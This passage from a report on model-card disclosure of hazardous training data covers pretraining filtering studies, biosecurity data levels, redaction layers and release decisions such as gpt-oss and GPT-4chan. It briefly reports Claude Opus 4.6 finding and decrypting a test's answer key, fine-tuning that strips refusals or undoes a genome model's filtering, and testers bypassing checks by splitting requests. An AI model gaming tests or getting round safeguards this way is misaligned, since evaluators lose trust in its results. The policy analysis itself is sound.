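The filtered models' resistance to further training is more encouraging, though the evidence is limited. After fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. But the models were small by current standards and lacked the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. A developer who cites the study in support of a much larger model is extrapolating and should state that on the card.

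### Why the researchers could be so open

EleutherAI says it published so much because the knowledge it filtered out was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers still printed only 100 of their terms, chosen at random, in the paper and decided not to release the documents that the filter had removed.

A developer that filters out real weapons knowledge has to withhold more, including its search terms and the titles of the papers it removed. But most of a filtering statement is numbers, and it is hard to see how a percentage removed, a miss rate or a pair of test scores would help anyone build a weapon. The danger therefore doesn't explain why so few companies say how much they removed.

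EleutherAI blames competition and the fear of copyright lawsuits. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the study, said of the large AI companies in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." Both commercial concerns are reasons to withhold a full description of the training data, but neither is a strong reason to withhold the error rate of one safety filter.

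### Excluding viruses from biological models

Some models train on biological sequences instead of text, such as the amino acid sequences of proteins or the DNA of genomes. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein or to design new proteins. Filtering this data is simpler in one respect, because databases usually record the organism each sequence came from. A developer can therefore exclude a whole group of viruses by name, without the classifier that would be needed to identify hazardous text.

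EvolutionaryScale trained the openly released version of its protein model ESM3 without viral sequences or sequences from a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The Arc Institute and its partners excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from the training data of their genome model Evo 2. In their own tests, Evo 2 modelled the genomes of these viruses poorly and could not usefully predict how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses.

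A good statement of what was filtered out names the excluded group and gives an example of something in it and something outside it. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes but kept those that infect bacteria, which are useful in research on new treatments for infections. "Trained without viruses" would therefore be false, and "trained without eukaryotic viruses" is accurate but means little to a funder or buyer who isn't a biologist.

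The most careful measurement of the effect comes from a different model family. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2, a predecessor of ESM3, at different sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins at three tasks: filling in missing amino acids, predicting the effects of mutations, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Performance on other proteins largely held up. The losses were concentrated in viruses that infect humans, where a biosecurity reviewer would want them, and grew with model size.

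Because the effect grew with model size in this family, a test on a smaller pair of models would have understated it. Nobody has shown that the same is true of language models trained on text. If a developer tests a smaller pair, the statement should give the size of those models and leave readers to allow for the difference.

Maiwald and colleagues also found that further training can restore the performance lost through filtering. They call filtering "moderately effective" at lowering performance on viral proteins, but not durable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the work, and AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. A developer who does so should state in the same paragraph that further training can undo the effect of filtering.

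*Deep Ignorance* found considerable resistance to further training in language models, while the protein study found little in protein models, so neither result can stand in for the other. A card for a biological model that cites only the language-model result would omit the less favourable but more relevant evidence.

### What the 2026 cards contain

O'Brien and colleagues found several mentions of filtering for harmful content in what large developers had published, but none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had judged the outcome. The main cards of 2026 are no better on this point, and one is briefer than the card before it.

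OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks" and, like the GPT-5 card, mentions safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive content. The corresponding section of the GPT-6 Astra card, published two months later, drops the classifiers and the mention of risks, and keeps only the reduction of personal information. OpenAI may well be using the same filters, but a reader comparing the two cards can't tell whether the filtering changed or only its description.

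Neither passage mentions weapons, so the August 2025 sentence about gpt-oss, though thin, is still more specific about hazardous data than what OpenAI wrote about the training data for either of these stronger models. This makes some sense, because OpenAI can rely on other safeguards for a closed model.

Anthropic's published research covers filtering in more detail than its model card does. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the company used a classifier to find and remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random baseline, which appears to mean that the model lost a third of its lead over guessing. The model kept its useful abilities.

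In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "classification" among its filtering methods but doesn't explain what it was for, so it's unclear whether the company now filters hazardous material out of its products' training data. The model can help with known weapons, so perhaps Anthropic tried filtering and the model learned the material anyway. Or perhaps the company kept the biology on purpose, since it offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted life scientists who need it. These explanations would have very different implications for anyone deciding whether to rely on filtering, and Anthropic could settle which is true with one sentence in the card.

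The omission is more worrying in an open-weight model such as Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model that Reflection AI released in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company filtered out personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves the detection of individual kinds of harm to future work. This admission is useful because a reviewer can conclude from it that Beam probably had no dedicated filter for weapons knowledge.

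Reflection AI is much more exact about refusals, reporting that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a few hundred steps of further training can consistently undo existing methods of teaching a model to hold back, so anyone who downloads Beam can remove that protection. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data might protect for longer, but Reflection AI has yet to build that safeguard.

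### An example of a filtering statement

Our company can document this better in about 150 words. The example below uses the invented figures from earlier in this section and invented test scores. We withheld the search terms, the threshold and the titles, and the example includes a note of these omissions, as SB 53 requires for redacted reports.

> Before pretraining, we removed virology papers that describe laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily or resist treatment. Two outside virologists defined what to remove. A term search found 90,000 virology papers, and a classifier removed 6,200 of them (0.0005% of pretraining tokens). The same filter removed 14 documents from our fine-tuning data. On 2,000 papers labelled by virologists, the filter caught 90% of the hazardous ones and wrongly removed 1.6% of the rest. We estimate that 540 hazardous papers remain, plus any the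 search missed. We screened only English text. In a matched pair of 1-billion-parameter models, filtering cut the score on a virology test from 41% to 29% (guessing scores 25%) and changed scores on general tests by less than one point. The model can still use hazardous information in a prompt, and further training may restore what we removed. For public safety, we withhold the search terms, the threshold and the titles. This statement covers version 1.0 only.

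## Grading hazardous data and deciding who may read the record

To build our company's virology filter, engineers trained a classifier to recognize dangerous papers, using examples that virologists had marked as hazardous. This classifier is a second model, deliberately trained on the kind of material the company kept out of the first model's training data, so it also needs a model card.

### Models that need hazardous data

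Although a classifier can't write a laboratory protocol, anyone with a copy could run it over a library of biology papers and read the ones it scores highest. This is a good reason to keep the classifier's weights private even if the company releases the chatbot's.

Vaccine researchers have a stronger reason to train on such data, because a model has to learn from mutations that let a virus escape antibodies in order to predict which others will. Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby (2026), in *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats*, describe AI as a powerful way to speed up work on vaccines and drugs for unpredictable outbreaks. Predictions of escape mutations could also help someone choose mutations for a weapon.

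Other researchers train on hazardous data to test whether a safeguard holds. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by some of their own team on Evo 2, the genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. After the team fine-tuned it on sequences from those viruses, it got better at predicting sequences outside its training data and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This is useful evidence about the safeguard, but it also left the team with a copy of Evo 2 in which the safeguard was partly undone. Researchers who train language models to deceive in order to study deception have a similar problem.

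A card for any of these models should add six things to the usual contents:

- the reason for using the data, and why safer data would not do
- the hazard grade of the data, and who assigned it
- the amount, in records as well as tokens
- who handled the data, by role, and how the developer vetted them
- the security around the data and the training run
- whether the weights may leave, and on what conditions

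Funders of laboratory research already ask some of these questions. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026) says that researchers working with agents capable of widespread harm must show that no safer research could achieve the same public-health goals. For example, an experiment that weakens a virus might answer the same question as one that strengthens it. The guidance also asks whether the institution screens its staff, controls access to sensitive data, and has a plan for reviewing hazardous information before publication. However, NTI is still developing its guidance for purely computational work and plans a separate framework for AI-enabled biological design. For now, a funder reviewing a proposal to train a model on hazardous data has to adapt questions written for laboratories.

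The last item on the list matters most for biological models. These models cannot judge a user's intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter checks on users for riskier tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, summarises the framework's four risk levels, the highest of which includes models trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with experimental data. The academic, who sits on promotion committees, doubts that researchers in academia will keep the weights of such models closed, because those committees reward open code and weights and most give no credit for a restricted release.

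### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

A card can give a hazard grade only if a scale exists. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some make their best guess and leave out viral data. Pannu and other researchers proposed a five-level scale in February 2026, in the paper by Bloomfield and colleagues and in a shorter article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026). Before the levels were proposed, more than 100 researchers had endorsed the principle of controlling biological data at a conference marking 50 years since geneticists met at Asilomar in California to set limits on their own experiments.

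The Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) run from 0 to 4. Each level keeps the controls of the one below and adds more.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main security measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Everyone | None; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants | Users with managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
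| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade tests | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks in the data |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a stated use | A trusted research environment, decoy records |
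| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potentially pandemic human viruses worse than the known natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance | Fuller provenance recording, facial recognition |

The BDL names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so data from a biosafety level 3 laboratory could belong at any BDL.

Much of the difference between the lower and upper levels comes from functional data, which link a change in a virus to how the virus then behaves. A genome on its own is usually BDL-1. A table showing which changes to that genome help the virus evade antibodies could be BDL-3 or BDL-4. Laboratories have to produce such tables through slow, costly experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues see that as an opportunity, because data may be easier to control than models now that computing power and code are widely available.

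The levels grade data more by the capability it could give a model than by the name of the pathogen. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues had already argued for testing models this way in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. A list of dangerous pathogens gives a clear rule, but it can't anticipate new threats, and it fits modern biotechnology poorly because researchers can move parts of one organism into another. A list can also make people feel safer than they are. Pannu and colleagues would keep lists for controlling access to the organisms themselves, for instance in export law.

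In practice, the scale needs lists of what belongs at each level. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for subjective judgement, and propose that a government board specify the virus families, types of data and quantities for each level. They criticise older American policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all use the same phrase. They call the scheme preliminary, and until someone writes the detailed rules, two careful experts could grade the same dataset differently. A card should therefore say who graded the data and which version of the scale they used.

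A grade of BDL-0 also doesn't mean that data are harmless. The four upper levels cover only viruses, so someone applying them strictly would grade data on dangerous bacteria or toxins BDL-0. The examples are sequences, structures and measurements, so it's unclear how to grade prose, including our company's virology papers.

Chemistry, nuclear technology and cybersecurity seem to have no equivalent scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules, governments classify nuclear weapon designs, and security specialists score software flaws by severity, but none of these systems grades a dataset by what a model could learn from it. So a developer that trains on data about nerve agents or ways to break into computers has to describe the hazard in its own words and say who assessed it.

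### Trusted research environments

At BDL-3 and above, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their programs to the data instead of downloading a copy. Before granting access, the operator checks a researcher's identity and purpose and has her institution sign an agreement. Her program runs on an isolated machine that accepts no connections from the internet. A person checks the results before they leave and may release statistics, for example, but not individual records. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way through the OpenSAFELY platform. Some environments also publish a log of every program run on real data, which gives reviewers a provenance record that the researcher did not write.

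A model trained in a secure data environment poses a risk that ordinary statistics do not, because its weights may carry what was dangerous in the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of raw weights for models trained on high-hazard content. The organisation guarding the data could also issue model cards stating which uses of the data it prohibits, which safety tests a model must pass before it can leave the environment, and which safeguards the developer must agree to use. Such a card would be more credible than most because that organisation would have written part of it.

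All of Us, a large health programme run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), lets researchers build models inside its platform but not take them out. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that this restriction may make All of Us a poor example for governing the biological data used to train AI, but accepts it as proof that an operator can keep the whole process, from data to finished tool, inside one platform.

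An environment for training large models is expensive because it needs a great deal of secure computing power, which Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for at first. Some of the measures in the table also don't work well yet. Watermarks may not survive editing, and nobody yet knows how to keep sensitive data durably hidden from the people who analyse them, which may be impossible. So if a developer writes "BDL-3 controls" on a card, the card should list the controls that were actually running.

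### Objections, and the case of COVID-19

The scale assumes that a model learns capabilities closely related to its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge evidence against this, since several models can already predict from sequences, without functional data, how well a virus will thrive. If large models can work out dangerous properties from data at the lower levels, guarding levels 3 and 4 will achieve much less, and the scale will need revision. The proposal also covers only newly created data, so anyone can still fine-tune a model on data that is already online.

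Critics also doubt that anyone can reliably separate hazardous data from harmless data. According to the National Academies, nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove so that a model can't predict greater virulence but can still predict that a vaccine is harmless. The only real option would be to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research. The protein-model experiments by Maiwald and colleagues partly answer this objection, because the models lost performance mainly on viruses. But vaccine designers need models that work well on viruses. Controlled access is better than exclusion here because vaccine designers can still apply to use the data.

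It is uncertain how many researchers would have to apply. On *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay open and that the top two levels would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories or fewer. She added that nobody tracks such datasets and that the least is known about private ones.

A more specific objection comes from *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post otherwise favorable to the proposal. The first genome of the virus was published openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and vaccine teams were using this work to choose candidates before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March. Under the scale,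 the genome would probably have needed only a registered account, but according to the post, many of the later studies could have been graded BDL-3 or BDL-4.

Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw the problem and say that governments should lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. The post argues that this exemption would be hardest to use when it was most needed. In January 2020, a panel would have had to decide whether a new virus was serious enough to qualify before anyone knew how serious it was, and the panel might never have met before.

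The exemption may also be too narrow. Pannu herself said on the podcast that the vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of years of research on the earlier SARS virus. Read literally, an exemption for the virus causing the outbreak would not cover restricted data on its relatives. Governments could fix both problems by including close relatives and lifting restrictions automatically at a fixed trigger, such as confirmed spread between people in two countries. But a false alarm would then release the data permanently, because nobody can recall data once they are online.

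The disagreement over sharing extends beyond one pandemic. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the WHO's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Most genomes would need only BDL-1 controls, so the two positions are closer than they seem, but even a registration form can deter a small laboratory in a poor country.

### What to tell whom

Grading settles who may use the data, but the developer still has to decide who may read the record describing them. This is difficult because reviewers and people who want to misuse the data often look for the same details. For example, search terms that would help someone plan an attack could also show a virologist that our company's filter missed a whole class of experiments.

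Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, recall that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications, and that the group built a basic laboratory with methods from the open literature. It never managed a large release. The case shows that some readers will try to misuse published research, but that reading it is a long way from having a weapon.

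Developers can ease the conflict by dividing the record into three layers. Anyone can read the public card. Named reviewers, such as a regulator, an auditor or a funder, can read a confidential annex after signing an agreement. The most dangerous material stays on the developer's premises or in a research environment, where an inspector can examine it but not take a copy. Each detail belongs in the most open layer where it gives no real help to someone intent on misuse.

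| Detail | Use to a reviewer | Use to a misuser | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts, error rates and test scores | Shows whether a safeguard works | Almost none | Public card |
| Names of sources | Shows whether the developer had the right to the data and looked in the right places | Shows where to find the material | Annex |
| Search terms | Show whether the filter covers the hazard | Provide a ready-made search | Annex, or inspection for the worst terms |
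| Classifier threshold | Shows how cautious the filter is | Little, unless they also have the classifier | Annex |
| Known gaps | Show where the safeguard fails | Show where to attack it | Size on the public card, location in the annex |
| The documents that best restored removed knowledge in a test | Little beyond what the amount and the score already show | Provide the shortest possible training set | Inspection |
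| Names of staff with access, and where the data are | Little, except during a visit | Show whom to bribe and where to break in | Inspection |

Atanda and colleagues at the research organisation RAND offer a method for the harder cases. Researchers score both the likelihood of misuse and the harm from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into a recommendation. From mildest to strictest, the recommendations are to publish everything, to publish the results without the methods or sensitive datasets, to share only with people who need to know, and not to do the research. In their example, a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for harm should be published without its methods.

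The grid is weakest for rare disasters, as Atanda and colleagues acknowledge. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of misuse can both score 1 for likelihood. If the misuse would kill a million people, the first means an average of 100 deaths and the second 10,000. They advise calculating such cases directly where possible.

One of their experts warned that information is very difficult to control once it has gone to a government, even on a need-to-know basis. A developer should therefore keep the annex short and leave the worst details for inspection. Posting an encrypted annex on a public website would be a poor alternative to inspection. According to the Cognitive Revolution's introduction to the Pannu interview, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on a test question, found the encrypted answers online and worked out how to decrypt them.

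### The H5N1 papers

Biologists have tried a middle layer before. In autumn 2011 two teams, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier, submitted papers on changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what the journals should print. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes five and a half weeks of argument across hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but withhold the methods and data.

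The advice was not binding, and it depended on an access system that did not exist. In a statement reproduced by the National Academies, the government said it was working on a way to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the details. The editors of *Nature* and *Science* would not decide until they knew how this would work, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. One researcher quoted there had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need such a system. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential* (2012) warned that maximising security could harm public health and science, and that maximising scientific progress could create security risks.

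The board reversed itself in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further review and revision. Both teams published that year. The lack of a channel for restricted sharing can't fully explain the reversal, because the board was by then reading revised manuscripts. But without one, the editors' only practical choices were to print everything or to withhold the details from flu researchers too. An AI developer who promises an annex "on request" but has no agreement, secure storage or named contact is in the same position.

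These disputes stayed rare. By 2016 the government had sent the board only six manuscripts in more than a decade, according to a statement hosted by the University of Maryland (2019). The statement also reports two known cases where editors rejected a paper because they and its authors could not agree on redactions. A board that can argue for weeks over six papers couldn't do so for every model card, so developers need fixed rules for routine details and a panel only for the hard cases.

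A recent example worked better because its organisers set up the access channel first. Microsoft researchers studied how AI-designed proteins might get past the safety checks on DNA orders. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that IBBIS, an international biosecurity non-profit, controls access to the sensitive data and code in tiers, so that legitimate researchers can still repeat the work. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed one of this kind.

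### When secrecy hides poor work

A developer with a bad filter has a motive to claim that publishing the filter's error rate would be dangerous. Readers of the public card can't tell whether the developer redacted information for safety or to avoid embarrassment, and the developer could use a confidential annex for everything it would rather not discuss.

The usual reply is that a developer can log and justify each redaction, as SB 53 already requires in part. A useful log would state the kind of detail withheld, the harm that publishing it could cause, who approved the decision, who outside the company has read the full text, and when the company will reconsider. It would also include a hash of the full text, so that the company can't alter the annex undetected after an accident.

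Such a log makes weak excuses easier to spot, because a reader can ask of each entry what the missing detail would let a misuser do that they couldn't do otherwise. A list of paper titles would clearly help a misuser, but a company that redacts its miss rate is probably protecting itself. Gaps in a filter are harder to judge because publishing them can help an attacker, so the table makes their size public and puts their location in the annex.

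However, a company writes its own log and can leave out redactions as easily as facts, so somebody independent has to compare the full version with the public one. Atanda and colleagues let an organisation's leaders call in independent reviewers for difficult cases, but the decision stays inside the organisation, and they accept that self-regulation can fall short. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral referee that is not hostile to scientists and does not fund them, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They note that the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer, and that the committees' decisions are hard to appeal. The referee they propose, a Pathogen Data Board, would need an act of Congress, though they suggest that the NIH could write interim rules.

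### One entry in three layers

Suppose a vaccine institute trains a model on measurements of how viruses escape antibodies. Everything in this example is invented. The public card might say:

> We built this model to find vaccine designs that keep working as a family of respiratory viruses changes. We first tried data from viruses that do not infect people, but the predictions were too poor to use. We then trained on 48,000 laboratory measurements from viruses that do infect people. Two outside virologists graded these measurements BDL-3, and eleven vetted staff had access to them. We trained the model in a trusted research environment, and its weights may not leave that environment. Approved users send questions and receive checked answers. Our testers tried 60 times to get a prohibited answer past the checks and succeeded twice. For public safety, we withhold the names of the viruses and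 source laboratories and the method used in those two attempts. These details are in an annex, and we publish its hash with this card.

The annex goes to the institute's funder and the national regulator:

> The measurements come from three laboratories. The attached list gives the virus family, type of experiment, date and terms of use for each batch. We applied BDL-4 controls to the 1,400 measurements (3%) on which the virologists disagreed. The output check blocks any answer that ranks more than 20 mutations. Both testers who got past it had split one request across several accounts. We now count requests by institution, and 40 further attempts have failed. We ask readers to report any copy of this annex that they find outside their organisation.

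The third layer is a set of instructions for the inspector:

> You will work in the research environment, on a machine with no internet connection. Recompute the hash of each batch. Choose 200 measurements at random and compare them with the laboratories' original records. Read the access log, which names the eleven staff, and repeat the two successful attempts. You may take away a signed form with the result of each check and the number of mismatches. You may not copy any measurement.

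If all 200 measurements match, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the 48,000, or roughly 700, differ from the originals. That figure wouldn't help anyone misuse the model, so the institute can include it in the next version of the public card.

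## Using the documents to decide on release

An inspector who finds that all 200 measurements match has confirmed what went into the model. Whoever decides on release still needs several more steps of reasoning to work out what people could do with it.

### From data to a release decision

Our company can publish its chatbot's weights, keep the weights and let users send requests through an API to a model the company runs, or not release the model at all. Its argument for publishing has four steps: the training data contained little dangerous virology, so the model knows little of it, strangers can't easily teach it more, and some safeguards will still work if they try to misuse it anyway.

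The company's filtering statement and provenance record are the best evidence for the first step, because the weights don't contain a list of the training data.

For the second step, documents can only support an expectation about what the model knows. A record that hazardous data went into a model is a good reason for caution, but a record that the developer removed such data is a weaker reason for confidence, because the model may have learned the same facts elsewhere. Only a test of the finished model can establish whether it has hazardous knowledge, and the testers need to switch off any safeguards outside the model first. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, spent a week testing an unreleased model with the biological content filters on its API disabled.

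Even good tests leave doubt. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests aren't strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, largely because the tests reveal only a limited amount.

The third step also needs to be tested by trying to modify the model. A card can help by stating whether the removed material is public. If anyone can download the papers, restoring the knowledge may take little more than computing power and skill, and the skill is getting easier to find. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may help users recreate abilities that a developer filtered out of a biological tool.

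The last step depends on how the company releases the model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* distinguishes between showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities and showing that it's safe despite having them. A filtering statement supports the first argument. Refusals, monitoring and checks on users support the second, but most of these disappear when anyone can download the weights. Open-weight models also refuse less to begin with. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the prompts on dangerous biology, while the most cautious model overall refused nearly all of them.

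If our company's full-size model scores close to guessing on dangerous virology, even after testers fine-tune it on public papers, publishing the weights would be reasonable. If the score jumps after fine-tuning, the filtering no longer justifies open weights, and the company should offer only an API. If the model scores high from the start and testers often get past the safeguards, the company should restrict it to vetted users or withhold it.

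Unlawful data can stop a release at the first step, regardless of the test results, because the objection may be to how the company obtained the data.

### The gpt-oss decision

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is an unusually well-documented example of this reasoning for an open-weight model. The company tested both the model itself and what a capable attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

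The researchers first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it to search the web for answers and to solve biology problems. In some of these problems, gpt-oss had to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The fine-tuned model answered written questions well but remained worse than experts at finding faults in protocols. On all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be under the threshold. On four outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

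OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Two outside organisations and an independent researcher also examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent, and discussed the other three highly urgent ones in its card. Other developers should also discuss the urgent recommendations they don't adopt, so that readers can judge those decisions for themselves.

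OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Two of those models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during OpenAI's review and strengthened its case. OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so it probably underestimated what attackers could do with the others and overstated what the release would add. But if every developer measures its model against the latest open release, the danger can keep growing even though each release seems to add little.

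The filtering claim seems to have had very little influence. Both of OpenAI's conclusions rest on test scores and would stand without the card's sentence about filtering. Wallace and colleagues also report that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets, which the card's pretraining section doesn't mention. To see whether this mattered, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without this reduction. The two models did about equally well on biology, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". The comparison is weaker evidence about the separate filter for weapons-related material, because OpenAI may have used that filter for both models.

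Wallace and colleagues see a possible benefit in this result. If cutting the data made little difference, an attacker might gain little by training the model on more of it. This is an inference from the scores, though, and it's reassuring only because the cut had so little effect.

The researchers write that the test results "contributed to" the decision to release, but OpenAI also weighed threat models and available safeguards. Outsiders can't see how much each factor counted. A developer could fix this by stating in the card whether it would have made the same decision without the filtering. If it would not have, a reviewer should check the filtering claim first.

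### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, released a language model fine-tuned on posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racist and misogynistic abuse. According to The Gradient, he dated the posts to 2016–2019 in the model card, listed the kinds of hate speech the model would very likely produce, and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits. He had already used bots running the model to write more than 30,000 posts on the same board.

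People already knew what this model could do, but they disagreed about whether Hugging Face, the platform hosting the weights, should let anyone download them.

Hugging Face at first kept the model available, partly because of the card. In a discussion on the model's page, *Decision to Post*, the platform's chief executive said the model could stay up if the card and Kilcher's video warned clearly about its problems and its browser demo stayed off. Critics replied that the main danger was automated mass posting by people who had downloaded the model, which neither condition would prevent. One of them, a doctor and safety researcher, proposed a registration system like those for medical datasets, where applicants describe their research and sign an agreement.

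Hugging Face rushed out a feature that made users request access, then disabled downloads. In a second discussion, *Conditions for availability*, its staff announced they had blocked the model indefinitely. They saw some research value in it, but could find no licence or access control that would ensure people used it only for research. They also said Kilcher had contacted them a few weeks before the release, and that they should have asked him to delay it.

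By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and copies were circulating elsewhere. Kilcher's card included file fingerprints so that people could check those copies, until Hugging Face told him to remove them. Another user later uploaded a copy to Hugging Face as *gpt4chan_model_float16*. That copy's readme file, where the platform keeps a model's card, is 21 bytes long, too short to contain any of Kilcher's warnings.

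Kilcher's card described the data and the likely harm accurately, and in its first decision Hugging Face treated that description as a safeguard. But a warning works only on people who read it and choose to follow it, and people can easily copy the weights without it. The card would have been more useful to Hugging Face before the release, as a reason to set up access controls first.

### Late and missing cards

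Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three promises that this appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, covering dangerous capabilities, limitations and the results of adversarial tests. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The passages Nolan and Kahn quote don't mention training data, so a card published on time might still have included little about it.

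On 2 April Google told the reporters that the documentation was "forthcoming". Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager", while Google said that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". Google promised in the card's introduction to publish further reports on dangerous capabilities, with one "coming soon", but that sentence is missing from the introduction to the 9 May version. A longer report followed in late June.

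The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. Google called the March model a preview and said it would publish a full technical report only when the model was generally available, although the public could already use it. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). That definition is better for safety because people can misuse a preview too.

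Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. That may well be true. But a late card means that nobody outside could examine the evidence before people began using the model, even if the company ran its tests.

Other companies also fell short that year. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch and said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it called "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 drew criticism for its brevity. Since then, California's SB 53 has legally required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report at or before release.

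A developer should also keep the date it first published each card. Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, gives only "Updated 27 June 2025" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a reader can't tell from it that the first card was late.

No developer appears to have publicly delayed or restricted a model in 2026 because of what its data records showed. The closest case is Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic held it back because of its capabilities, and the model card explained that decision rather than prompting it.

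### Access between open and closed

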